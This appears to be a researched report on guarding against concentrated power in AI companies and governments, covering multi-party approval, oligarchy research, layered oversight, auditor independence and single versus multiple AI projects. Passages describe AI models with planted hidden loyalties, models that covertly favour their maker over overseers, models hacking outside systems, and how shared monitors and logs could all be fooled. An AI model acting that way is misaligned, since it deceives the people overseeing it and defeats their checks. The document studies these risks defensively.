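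For models without guardrails, Forethought suggests logging all use and requiring permission from several people, or not creating such models at all. The hardest problem is fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular task. Researchers do this constantly, and it could remove a model's guardrails. If a company guarded the original weights but let any researcher fine-tune a copy, a single researcher could easily avoid the permission requirement.

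Security at AI companies usually aims to stop thieves and dishonest employees, but Forethought wants it to work against senior executives too. A chief executive would have no master password and could not approve their own requests or change the list of approvers alone. Forethought also recommends that a team try to gain unauthorised access and plant hidden loyalties in AI systems under realistic conditions. A useful version of this test would give the team an executive's powers, including the power to threaten people's jobs.

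Anthropic has adopted two-party authorisation for access to model weights, one of more than 100 security controls listed in its *Activating ASL3 Protections* (May 2025). These controls were aimed mainly at criminals and other attackers outside government. Anthropic's safety policy at the time covered basic insider risk but excluded insiders who already had lasting access to the systems that process the weights. Requiring a second approver makes it harder for one employee to steal a model, but it is weak evidence that the company could stop its own leaders.

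The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a task force of more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI laboratories, that is writing a stricter standard for protecting AI systems from the most capable states. The standard covers insiders as well as hackers. Whether it restrains executives will depend on who can grant exceptions.

### Ways around the rule

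Five approvers who all report to the chief executive may give little more protection than one, for the same reason that a person who appoints every member of a council can control it. A company could instead choose two of the five approvers from its own staff and make the others a trustee, an outside auditor and a regulator. If any three could approve an action, the staff would need the agreement of at least one outsider. But the three outsiders could approve an action without anyone from the company, even a transfer of the model's weights to themselves. Requiring at least one approval from each side, as well as three in total, would prevent either side from acting alone.

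The rule may not control what a recipient does with an approved copy. If three holders let the company send its weights to a defence ministry for one project, the ministry can run the model on its own computers, fine-tune it or copy it again without asking them. The holders keep more control if the ministry uses the model through the company's servers, because they can then end its access. The ministry may refuse to depend on a company in this way, in which case the holders should treat the transfer as permanent when they decide whether to approve it.

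Approval can also become routine. If a company has 200 requests a day and each takes five minutes to check properly, every approver needs almost 17 hours a day. Approvers will start approving requests without checking them properly, and each may assume that another has. Forethought warns that security measures that slow work are less likely to survive pressure, so companies have a practical reason to keep the list of protected actions short.

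Even when there are few requests, approvers may not understand what they are signing. A request to start a training run might describe the run's purpose in one sentence and refer to thousands of lines of AI-written code. Three honest approvers could all sign it without knowing what the run will do.

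## How expert knowledge becomes power, and how outsiders can check it

Approvers who can't read the code behind a training run have to ask someone who can, and the answer will usually decide how they vote. A technical elite is a small group whose specialist knowledge and system access others depend on, such as the few engineers who train and test an AI company's models. These engineers may have no seat on the council that oversees the company, but they choose what to measure, what to report and what to describe as possible. If they never test whether a model favours its maker, the council will have no test results showing whether it does. If they say that withdrawing a model from hospitals would take six months, a council without engineers has little basis for insisting on a week.

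The choice of tests can matter a lot. Suppose a dangerous model has a 50% chance of passing each of ten safety tests, independently. A company that runs all ten and reports only passes can truthfully report three about 95% of the time. If the council picks three tests beforehand and sees every result, the model passes all three only 12.5% of the time.

### Michels's iron law of oligarchy

The sociologist Robert Michels, in *Oligarchy*, an extract from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, argued that every large organisation ends up under the control of a few people. He studied socialist parties and trade unions, which were committed to equality and so should have been the least likely to do this. His "iron law" rests on four premises:

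1. Thousands of members cannot settle every question themselves, so they appoint delegates.
2. As the organisation grows, the delegates' work becomes too complicated for volunteers, and full-time officials take over.
3. These officials learn things that ordinary members don't know, so the members can neither judge their work properly nor replace them quickly.
4. The officials come to regard their posts as their own and use their position to keep them.

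Michels concluded that members keep the right to dismiss their leaders but can rarely use it. In the terms used for AI companies, the members have formal authority while the leaders have actual authority.

He thought the main cause was that leaders become technically indispensable, which lets them win arguments by threatening to leave. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialists in the Italian parliament resigned after disagreeing with their party's members over a general strike. Voters re-elected all but three. OpenAI's staff used a similar threat in 2023 to bring back Sam Altman.

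The third premise is the easiest to attack because it assumes that only the current officials have the necessary knowledge. If another group could take over immediately, the members could safely dismiss those officials.

### A printers' union with two parties

In the early 1950s Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied the International Typographical Union, a printers' union in which two lasting political parties competed in free elections and often replaced each other in office. Lipset (1988) called it the most democratic labour organisation in North America at the time.

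The researchers interviewed ordinary members, the chairmen of workplaces and the leaders of both parties in New York. They sampled workplaces rather than individuals, so they could compare men with similar backgrounds in large and small print shops. Their basic sample had only 434 men, but they found large and consistent differences between men in different surroundings.

The opposition party weakened Michels's third premise. Its leaders knew the union's business and wanted the incumbents' jobs, so they had a strong reason to expose the incumbents' mistakes. An AI council could create a similar opposition by giving its minority members their own analysts and the same access to records as the majority.

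It is less clear whether other organisations could reproduce the printers' success. According to AcaWiki's *Union democracy*, the study attributed it to a combination of the union's history, rules and internal divisions, and printers' status and culture. The researchers mostly compared two factors at a time, so they could not estimate how much each contributed. They also chose the union because it was unusual. Its success disproves a law that allows no exceptions, but is weak evidence of how common exceptions are.

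### What happened in 683 wikis

Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, tested Michels's law on many more organisations. They started with 76,473 wikis (websites that volunteers write together) hosted by the company Wikia. They kept the 1% with the most contributors and removed those with faulty data, which left 683 wikis with complete records up to April 2010.

A wiki's administrators can delete pages and block users. The software doesn't limit their number, and appointing another requires no extra resources, so a growing wiki has no technical need to keep the group small. Shaw and Hill estimated what happened as the number of contributors grew, adjusting for the wiki's age and how busy it was. The table converts their results into the effect of doubling the number of contributors.

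| Weekly measure | Change when contributors double |
|---|---|
| Odds of appointing a new administrator | About 14% lower |
| Administrators' edits to pages about rules and policy | About 2% higher |
| Experienced contributors' edits that administrators undid | About 3% higher |

All three changes are in the direction Michels predicted, but the last two are tiny. Shaw and Hill's text makes them look much larger by linking increases of 3% and 5% to 1% growth in accounts. According to their regression table, those increases correspond to accounts growing about 2.7-fold. Shaw and Hill also acknowledge that contributors might not notice one more undone edit every several weeks.

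Early members of an online community can keep control even when the software makes it easy to share. On a wiki about Seattle, for example, contributors kept arriving until 2010, but nobody became an administrator after late 2005. This suggests that technical necessity is not the only cause of oligarchy.

*Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet*, a case study of Wikipedia, traced how the site's policy on verifying facts developed and found many things that slowed or prevented oligarchy. Together with the printers' example, this suggests that the tendency Michels found is strong but that organisations can resist it.

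Open access alone doesn't seem to be enough to keep power from concentrating in a few people. *Agentic Analysis for Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) examines the development of ERC-8004, a technical standard for AI agents that anyone could help write. A few people with the time and reputation to stay involved ended up deciding which proposals were ready and which objections had substance. Publishing everything is not enough either. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) reviews online organisations whose members vote through public blockchain records, and reports that voting power is often heavily concentrated even though outsiders can see who holds it.

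### How rotation can make the problem worse

Some early English trade unions appointed delegates in rotation or by lot, but Michels writes that they could no longer rely on these methods once the work required particular skills. In many places, leaders of the German Socialist Party took turns nominating one another as delegates to party congresses. This rotation helped the leaders avoid competing with each other and left ordinary members with little to decide.

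Term limits in US state legislatures provide better evidence of what happens when overseers leave on schedule but the people they oversee stay. Twenty-one states adopted them in the early 1990s, and fifteen still had them in 2011, with limits of six to twelve years. At one point, 84% of Michigan's upper house members were new.

For *The effects of term limits on state legislatures*, Carey, Niemi and colleagues (2006) surveyed legislators in all 50 states in 2002 and compared states with and without term limits. In states with limits, governors and the bureaucracy had more power over legislation, while majority party leaders and committee chairs had less. Niemi and Rulison (2011) reviewed this and other research in *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures*. They found that informed observers such as reporters and legislative staff also saw governors and civil servants as more influential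 in these states, and that legislators supervised government agencies less, largely because they lacked experience. Their review does not give the size of these shifts in influence.

Surveys measure what people believe about influence, and states that adopted term limits may already have had stronger governors. Bruce Cain and Thad Kousser avoided the first problem by analysing bill histories, votes and budget figures from California. *How Have Term Limits Affected the California Legislature?*, a brief on their work from the Public Policy Institute of California, reports that after term limits the legislature became less likely to alter the governor's budget and that its oversight of the executive "declined significantly". Other changes in California politics could explain part of this, but these findings are consistent with what legislators in other states reported.

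The evidence that staff gained influence is weaker. Carey, Niemi and Powell's earlier survey of nearly 3,000 legislators found that power seemed to be moving to governors and "possibly legislative staffers".

The evidence on whether term limits strengthen lobbyists is mixed. New legislators depend more on lobbyists for information, but Niemi and Rulison found that new legislators also trust lobbyists less, and that lobbyists lose the veterans they spent years getting to know. *K Street on main* found that term limits were associated with fewer lobbyists working for several clients at once, work that depends on lasting relationships with lawmakers. But in Michigan, which had the strictest limits, *Evaluating the Effects of Term Limits on the Michigan Legislature*, by the state's Citizens Research Council, concluded that they had failed to end "cozy relationships with lobbyists".

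An AI council that replaced its members every few years would probably see a similar shift. The company would have to win over new people, but those people would know less than its engineers and have less time to learn. Rotating only the chair among sitting members does much less damage, because the former chairs remain on the council.

### How three seats can steer nine

A company could use this advantage even over a council whose members never changed, as in the 80,000 Hours scenario where Apex AI holds only three of nine seats. The table lists the events in that scenario and marks where an independent source could have interrupted them.

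| What happens | What could have broken the chain |
|---|---|
| In 2029 the government puts US AI development under a classified council. Apex supplies its security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. | A separate security supplier could have stopped Apex from controlling what reached the members. |
| By 2032 the president wants to block a merger between Apex and Paradox AI, which would control 60% of the computing power behind US AI. The council's economic models forecast disaster if he does. | Government economists with their own model could have rerun the forecast and tested its assumptions. |
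| The council's AI systems, all built by Apex, subtly favour the company. Less advanced models cannot detect this. | Investigators with equally capable AI and full access could have looked for the bias. |
| Citizens ask their own AI advisers about the merger. Most of these are weaker Apex or Paradox models, and they defend it. | A model from a developer with no stake in the merger could have given the case against it. |
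| By 2035 systems from the two companies draft most proposals, evaluate the options and filter what other members see. | The council's own staff could have drafted alternatives and briefed members directly. |

An independent source could help even if it were sometimes wrong. A second forecast that showed only mild harm from blocking the merger would have given the other six members a reason to ask questions.

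The first link matters most because if Apex's security system decides which documents reach the council, an outside economist's forecast may never arrive. A council could reasonably buy analysis from several companies, including those it oversees, but it should not let any of them control its communications.

### Staff who work for the council

The council's most direct remedy is to employ its own engineers, who can choose the tests, run them on the company's systems and judge whether a withdrawal really takes six months. They would need access to the company's unreleased models.

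State legislatures partly made up for the experience they lost to term limits. Niemi and Rulison report that legislators tended to hire more experienced staff after the limits arrived. In California, bills became broader and more complex, possibly because members relied more on staff to draft them.

A council that hires its own engineers but cannot judge their work depends on them instead of on the company. Letting members see the raw results and giving members in the minority separate analysts would make it harder for one senior adviser to control what everyone knows. The council's budget should also come from outside the company and be large enough to pay its best people well, so that they don't leave for the company after a year.

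### Advice from rival AI systems

A council could also put the same question to AI systems from competing developers. It would need to give each system the original data rather than a shared summary. The council could then ask each system to look for errors in the others' answers, and have its staff investigate where the systems disagree.

The choice of rival matters because some rivals share the interests of the company being checked. In the Apex scenario, Paradox's models were no check on the merger because Paradox was part of it. A genuine competitor might exaggerate Apex's faults, but its accusations would still be useful if staff could verify them. If the question is whether to regulate all AI companies more strictly, however, every developer may want the same answer, and agreement among their systems would be little evidence that the answer is right.

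A weaker rival system may also miss what a stronger one is doing. 80,000 Hours therefore proposes sharing the best AI capabilities widely where that is safe, and otherwise with several trusted bodies, including Congress and auditors. In an interview with Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar of Forethought similarly suggested that several branches of government should have access to the best systems. She expects AI to produce information so fast that journalists and courts will need AI to filter what they read. If they all use one company's filter, that company could influence them all without controlling them.

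### Overlapping terms and a proper handover

Staggered terms, like those of Venice's chief sages, keep some experienced members on a council, but newcomers still need training. Almost every legislature with term limits set up programmes for new members, and many began choosing future leaders early to give them time to prepare. Niemi and Rulison judge that these measures helped somewhat but may not make up for lost time. Training can also create a new elite. Michels describes a party school in Berlin that prepared workers for posts in the socialist movement. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 101 already worked for the movement or got a job in it after the course, and the other 40 went back to manual labour.

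He also describes how Italy's early farm workers' leagues let all members see the accounts at any time, partly so that each could learn bookkeeping and be able to take over the leadership. An AI council could similarly require every member to follow one safety evaluation from the choice of tests to the final report. Outgoing members could leave written notes on their doubts and the questions the company had avoided, since official minutes may record only the decisions.

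### Protecting people who speak up

All these remedies help the council examine what it already knows about. If the company runs a secret project, the council may learn about it only from someone inside. 80,000 Hours recommends stronger whistleblower protection, which would make it harder for insiders to conspire and for executives to suppress their staff's concerns.

How much whistleblower protection helps depends on how many people know about the project. Suppose 20 employees know about a secret project and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 64%. If legal protection doubles each person's chance to 10%, the chance of at least one report rises to 88%. If AI does most of the work and only three people know, the same protection raises that chance from 14% to just 27%. Whistleblower laws are therefore likely to become less effective as AI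 replaces staff, unless AI systems keep records that the company's leaders cannot alter and the council can read.

For protection to work, employees must be able to report a danger before it causes harm, even if the company has broken no law. Confidentiality agreements should not stop them from telling the council, and contractors need the same protection as permanent staff. In a classified project like the one in the Apex scenario, insiders also need someone with clearance they can legally talk to. That person should have technical staff who can judge whether a report, such as one about altered training data, matters.

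### When experts should prevail

Giving outsiders more control has dangers too. A council without security specialists might learn that a model has found serious weaknesses in hospital software and order the company to publish the full list at once, reasoning that patients have a right to know. Attackers could then use the list before the hospitals had repaired anything. The company's engineers would be right to resist, even though a self-interested technical elite would also resist outsiders.

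Niemi and Rulison cite research in which term-limited state legislators knew less about issues and procedure, but found no clear evidence that their legislatures passed worse laws. This is somewhat reassuring, but legislators have staff to draft their bills and can amend a bad law the following year. A council cannot recall a published list of weaknesses or leaked model weights, so a mistake caused by ignorance could do far more harm.

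A reasonable compromise is to let experts delay an order but not overrule it. The engineers could suspend publication for three days by giving written reasons, which specialists from outside the company would review. The council would then decide whether to publish the list, wait until the hospitals had made their repairs, or release only a summary. To delay publication further, the engineers would have to persuade the council again.

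## How layers of oversight work and how they fail together

In a dispute like the one over the hospital software, the engineers, the outside specialists and the council can each be wrong. Layered oversight uses several checks in sequence, so that a later check may catch what an earlier one missed. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI), agreeing to this kind of oversight for advanced AI models. A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

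### What each layer can see and stop

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of the accord's text. Each company promised to have internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently, and an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports. The accord says little about what each layer can stop, so the last column of the table reflects how companies usually work.

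| Layer | What it can see | Who hears from it | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Models' abilities and behaviour during training and use | The staff who run the controls, and through them the board committee | Actions that engineers have set the controls to block |
| Internal team | Whether the controls work | Management and the board committee | Problems that management lets it fix |
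| Outside auditor | Whatever the company agrees to show it | The board committee | Nothing directly |
| Board committee | Mainly what the other layers report | The rest of the board | A release or a project, if the board gives it that power |

The committee must make sure that staff fix the problems it hears about, but unlike OpenAI's safety committee, it has no explicit right under the accord to halt a release. The accord also gives neither the government nor the public a right to read the reports, so they go no further than the board.

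Staff may notice a danger and be unable to stop it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Heeding the warnings might not have prevented the hacking, but the staff who gave them evidently lacked the authority to make the company act.

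The accord itself contained no dates. On 3 December the White House published several, after its AI task force had met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of its board committee to review compliance.

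The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can hire its auditor a month before settling the standards the auditor is supposed to check.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose that each of four layers of oversight misses 20% of abuses and stops the rest. If the layers fail independently, all four miss the same abuse with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, so only one abuse in 625 would get through.

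A common cause is one event or influence that disables several supposedly separate checks at once. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside power supply, and the tsunami that followed left only one of thirteen emergency generators supplying power. Most of the plant's backups were vulnerable to the same flood. The generator that kept supplying power stood on higher ground and was air-cooled, so it did not need the seawater pumps that the tsunami had wrecked.

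If a common cause disables all four layers 5% of the time, the share of abuses they miss rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0016, or about 5.2%, which is 32 times as high as before. The next table shows the effect of various improvements.

| Arrangement | Abuses missed |
|---|---|
| Four layers with a 5% common cause | 5.2% |
| Add a fifth layer that the same cause can disable | 5.0% |
| Keep four layers but halve the share that each one misses | 5.0% |
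| Keep four layers but halve the common cause to 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Add a layer that the common cause cannot disable, even if it misses half of all abuses | 2.6% |

A fairly poor check that nobody inside the company can switch off therefore adds more protection than an excellent fifth check inside it.

The calculation also assumes that every layer can stop an abuse by itself. If the chief executive is responsible for the abuse, normally only the board can overrule them. Suppose the controls, the internal team and the auditor together miss 0.8% of abuses (0.2³) and report the rest to the board committee. If the committee fails to act on 20% of those reports, about 20.6% of abuses go ahead, and better auditing would barely reduce that figure. Sending the same reports to a second body with the power to intervene would cut the figure to about 4.8%, if that body also fails 20% of the time, independently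 of the committee.

### What the accord's layers have in common

The chief executive is the most obvious common cause of failure across the layers. The people who run the controls and the people who check them work for the same management, which sets their budgets and decides their promotions. Management may also choose the outside auditor, agree on what the audit will cover and pay for it. A chief executive could therefore weaken all three layers without hacking anything, by cutting a budget, promoting a friend and narrowing the auditor's contract.

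The board committee adds a separate check only if the chief executive cannot choose its members. Mark Zuckerberg can replace Meta's directors, and Elon Musk has the votes to replace those at SpaceX, which owns xAI. Each could therefore influence all four layers at his company. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation reduce this risk because they choose most or all of the directors. But a trust or foundation that relies on the company's account of its models will still miss the problems the company misses.

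Shared records can also make layers of oversight fail together. If the internal team, the auditor and the committee all rely on the same logs of what a model did, anyone who can edit the logs can mislead all of them. Using one AI model for every check creates a similar danger. A company may use its own model to read millions of log entries for the internal team and give the auditor the same tool. If someone has planted a hidden loyalty in that model, both the team and the auditor may miss the entries that matter. An auditor can avoid much of this problem by copying the raw records as the system produces them and reading them with another developer's model.

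The 5% figure makes some sense for an ordinary employee, who would need luck to find every layer disabled. A chief executive can deliberately disable the layers and wait to act until they are weak. If a chief executive has a 50% chance of disabling all four, the layers will miss at least half of their abuses, however well they work on everyone else's.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

An auditor who depends on the audited company for future work has a reason to overlook its faults. The best evidence on how much this matters, and how to correct it, comes from an experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

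Gujarat required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured the pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. The researchers and the regulator randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a different system for two years:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory could not choose a lenient one.
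- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Other technicians went back to a random sample of factories soon afterwards and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors who had reported more accurately earned more.

The remaining factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Independent technicians repeated measurements at these factories too, to check how honest the auditors' reports were. The ordinary audits showed 7% of factories above the legal limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), while the repeat measurements showed 59%. Many auditors had reported figures just below the limit.

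Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met a pollution standard. The factories responded by reducing their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the factories that had polluted most.

Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the new system caused the improvement. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because factories in the new system received all the changes together. The regulator's powers also mattered. It could close a factory or have its water and electricity cut off, and it reserved these measures for the worst offenders, which may be why they cleaned up most. Honest reports might have changed much less if the regulator had been unable to act on them.

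The same four economists later found that more inspections do not necessarily help. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), they doubled the rate of government inspections at randomly chosen factories, and compliance rose only slightly. The extra inspections found fewer extreme polluters than inspectors found when they chose the factories themselves. So although random assignment is a good way to choose auditors, a regulator may do better to use its own judgment about which companies to inspect more closely.

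### Who audits the AI auditors?

Under the accord, AI companies hire their own auditors, much as Gujarat's factories did before the reform. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. Desai also warns that an evaluator might help design a company's controls and then judge them, or agree to examine so little that a favourable report misleads its readers. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from strict accreditation rules, but the accord's text supports these criticisms.

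An auditor can be under strong financial pressure to go easy on a client. Suppose an audit is worth 10 million dollars a year and the company normally renews the contract with 90% probability. A renewed contract brings in an average of 100 million dollars over its remaining life, ignoring interest. If a harsh report cuts the chance of the next renewal to 50%, the report costs the auditor an expected 40 million dollars, or four years' fees. If auditors are instead assigned at random and paid centrally, an auditor loses nothing by being honest about one client.

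Six developers could pay into a common fund, which would assign each of them an evaluator from an approved pool. A second evaluator would repeat a random sample of the tests. Repeating a test should be easier in one respect than it was in Gujarat, because a factory's smoke changes from day to day, while a company can preserve the exact model that the first evaluator tested. A fingerprint of the weights would show whether the model had changed.

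Other differences make the Gujarat system harder to copy. Its auditors measured pollution against legal limits, but no single measurement shows how dangerous a model is or whether it has a hidden loyalty. Hundreds of factories needed audits, but there are only a few frontier developers and few people who can evaluate their models. Many evaluators will have worked for one developer or hope to work for another. Giving a changing group of outsiders access to unreleased models also creates more opportunities for theft.

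Some people prefer government evaluators because there are so few companies to assess. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that with roughly five leading laboratories, government assessments could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. They would certainly be more independent of the companies, but they would give officials more control, and the public might not be able to check how officials used it. A June 2026 executive order, the Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for classified benchmarking of AI models. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organisations asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, because the public needs to be able to oversee the government too. An auditing fund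 would be harder for a president to capture if the legislature appointed some of its managers and received the auditors' reports.

### Legal duties on frontier developers

A law can add a layer of oversight whose members the chief executive doesn't appoint or pay. The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the strongest powers now in force. Since August 2025 it has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test the models, protect them from theft, assess and reduce severe risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, evaluating models itself, and making companies restrict or withdraw models from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The duties apply mainly to models that companies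 put on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

California's law, SB 53, relies on disclosure. Since January 2026 it has required companies that develop the largest models and have yearly revenue above 500 million dollars to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. They must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident within 15 days. They must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which partly fills the gap that Forethought identified in 2025. The law also protects certain whistleblowers. But no Californian official can use it to stop a release, and the maximum penalty is 1 million dollars per violation. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

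Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Politico published the confidential draft in October 2026. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

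Requiring a court's approval helps limit the concentration of power, because a president could not shut down an uncooperative company on their own. But officials would struggle to prove that a catastrophe is imminent when most of the evidence is inside the company, and by the time they have proof, someone may have copied the model's weights. A law could instead let a regulator suspend a release for a few days and require a court to approve any longer ban. The regulator could then act on early evidence without gaining a permanent veto.

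The Institute for Security and Technology examined a different federal proposal, under which developers would have to submit models to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A staff shortage would therefore weaken the law without anyone voting to change it. For example, if five companies each released six models a year and one team needed 30 days to test each model, testing would take 900 team-days a year. CAISI would need three teams to keep up, and a government that wanted to help a favoured company could quietly fund only one.

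### The case for voluntary controls

The Trump administration prefers cooperation with the industry to regulation. The vice president praised this approach at the launch of the administration's accord with the industry, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The administration's AI task force also has a mandate to prevent "overregulation", according to *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but notes that it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

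Speed is the best argument for voluntary controls. The six companies signed the accord in September and are supposed to have auditors by the end of December. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until more than five years later. Companies also know their systems better than legislators do, and can change a test as soon as they learn that a new model has made it useless. Under the accord, they will meet regularly to update their standards. A law that named particular tests might require a company to keep running them after they had stopped measuring anything important.

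These advantages matter most for choosing the tests, and a law can require testing while leaving that choice to experts. The EU does roughly this through a code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. A legal duty also protects a cautious company from rivals that would otherwise gain by skipping the tests.

Companies can sign a voluntary promise quickly and still be slow to keep it. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. METR counted only twelve companies that had published one. If an executive who signed the promise leaves, no law obliges the successor to keep it. A company would probably not face a lawsuit for openly abandoning the promise, though it might for falsely telling investors that it had an independent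 auditor.

Some of the signers also think voluntary controls are not enough. Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", as Basu reports, and its text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. OpenAI argues for independent oversight in *a blueprint for a federal framework* and expects AI that speeds up its own development to create problems "that existing institutions are not equipped to address". If AI does speed up its own development, quick changes to the tests will become more necessary, but executives will also have a greater advantage over any outsider who relies on their cooperation.

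### Safety failures and abuse by leaders

Most of these layers are meant to find models that behave in ways their makers did not want. The accord's controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack other systems "in unintended ways". The internal team and the auditor check whether the controls are "operating as intended". If a chief executive secretly ordered a model to break into a rival's network or draft plans for controlling an election, the model would be doing what the person in charge intended, and an auditor could find every control working.

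California's law has a similar gap. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers models that help people make weapons of mass destruction, that evade the control of their developer or user, or that carry out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. It might not cover a cyberattack that an executive personally supervised. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The EU's code of practice lists four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The last two could cover some abuses by a company's leaders, but the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

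The same auditors could look for abuse by leaders if their contracts required it. They could check whether any executive's account is exempt from logging, whether a model's instructions place one person's orders above the law, and whether a model behaves differently when orders appear to come from the chief executive. They would need the right to question staff without managers present and to report their findings directly to a regulator. Where the government is the customer, they would also need to be able to report to a body that doesn't answer to the president, such as a legislative committee with the clearance to read the report.

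## One AI project or several

A legislative committee with the right to read an auditor's report may still be unable to check it if nobody outside the company has AI good enough to test the company's own. A rival developer might have such AI, which is one reason to want several separate AI projects, meaning companies or government programmes that train the most capable models. Others would prefer a single project under government control because they worry more about developers racing carelessly or a model being stolen. Forethought noted in 2025 that a US congressional commission had already called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI.

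### How a single project could make a takeover easier

A single project would be very hard to inspect, because nobody outside it would know as much about planting and finding hidden loyalties. Its own auditing systems might also share the loyalty they were looking for. If several projects were similarly advanced, one developer's systems could monitor another's wherever a betrayal would be disastrous, such as in an army's command network.

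A monopoly also has less reason to share its models. Companies that compete for customers try to sell better models sooner and at lower prices. A single project could keep its best model to itself for years, leaving the legislators and journalists who were supposed to restrain it with much weaker ones.

The government and the military would also depend on one supplier, so a hidden loyalty or a security flaw could affect all their systems at once. Buying weapons from two manufacturers wouldn't solve this if both designed them with the same project's AI. Forethought therefore wants several manufacturers, and wants them to use AI from several projects.

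Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) also argues that the government would work more closely with a single project than it could with each of five, because there is only one president, with limited time. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all the work people are paid for.) The project would gain government resources, and the government and the project would each become less able to restrain the other.

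### The case for a single project

Developers who fear losing a race have a reason to skimp on safety, and merging their projects removes that reason. If the merged project pooled the computing power of all western companies, it might also get further ahead of China. A project with a year's lead can spend six months of it on safety and still finish first. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) argues that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable once progress becomes very fast. A monopoly could also ban the most dangerous uses of AI without losing business to a less careful competitor.

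Security may be the strongest argument for a single project. If each of five projects has a 10% chance of having its model weights stolen, the chance that at least one does is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). A single project could be four times as vulnerable as each of the five and still be slightly safer than the five together. It would probably be better protected than that, since a government could guard it as closely as its own secrets.

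With a single project, fewer people would also control dangerous capabilities. The essay *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) argues that the more people command AI able to invent weapons or take over, the more likely one of them is to be vicious enough to use it that way. It also argues that competition for power tends to favor vicious people and corrupt the winners, and concludes that maximal concentration may be the safest route. Brown's history of the Soviet Union counts against this conclusion, because Stalin had already defeated his main rivals by 1937, when the worst of the shootings began.

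The more moderate arguments for a merger are harder to dismiss, but Forethought gives reasons to doubt each one. China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal the American model weights. Regulation could slow a race between companies without merging them, and rivals sometimes improve safety by examining each other's models. A merged project would also be more bureaucratic.

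Forethought's 2024 note calls the overall effect of merging AI projects very unclear, but its best guess is that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. That guess partly reflects the authors' view that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher has a good reason to prefer one project that can stop and wait. Forethought's 2026 note tentatively prefers a single project, provided that several countries control it.

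### Who should have access to what

Forethought compares four options for who should have access to a dangerous capability. The comparison covers the risk of a coup and the risk of proliferation to terrorists or hostile states.

| Who has access | Risk of a coup | Risk of proliferation |
|---|---|---|
| No one | Low, unless one person can get around the guardrails and use the capability alone | Lowest |
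| One actor | Very high | Low |
| Several trusted actors | Lower, because they can resist one another | Higher, because more people could leak or misuse it |
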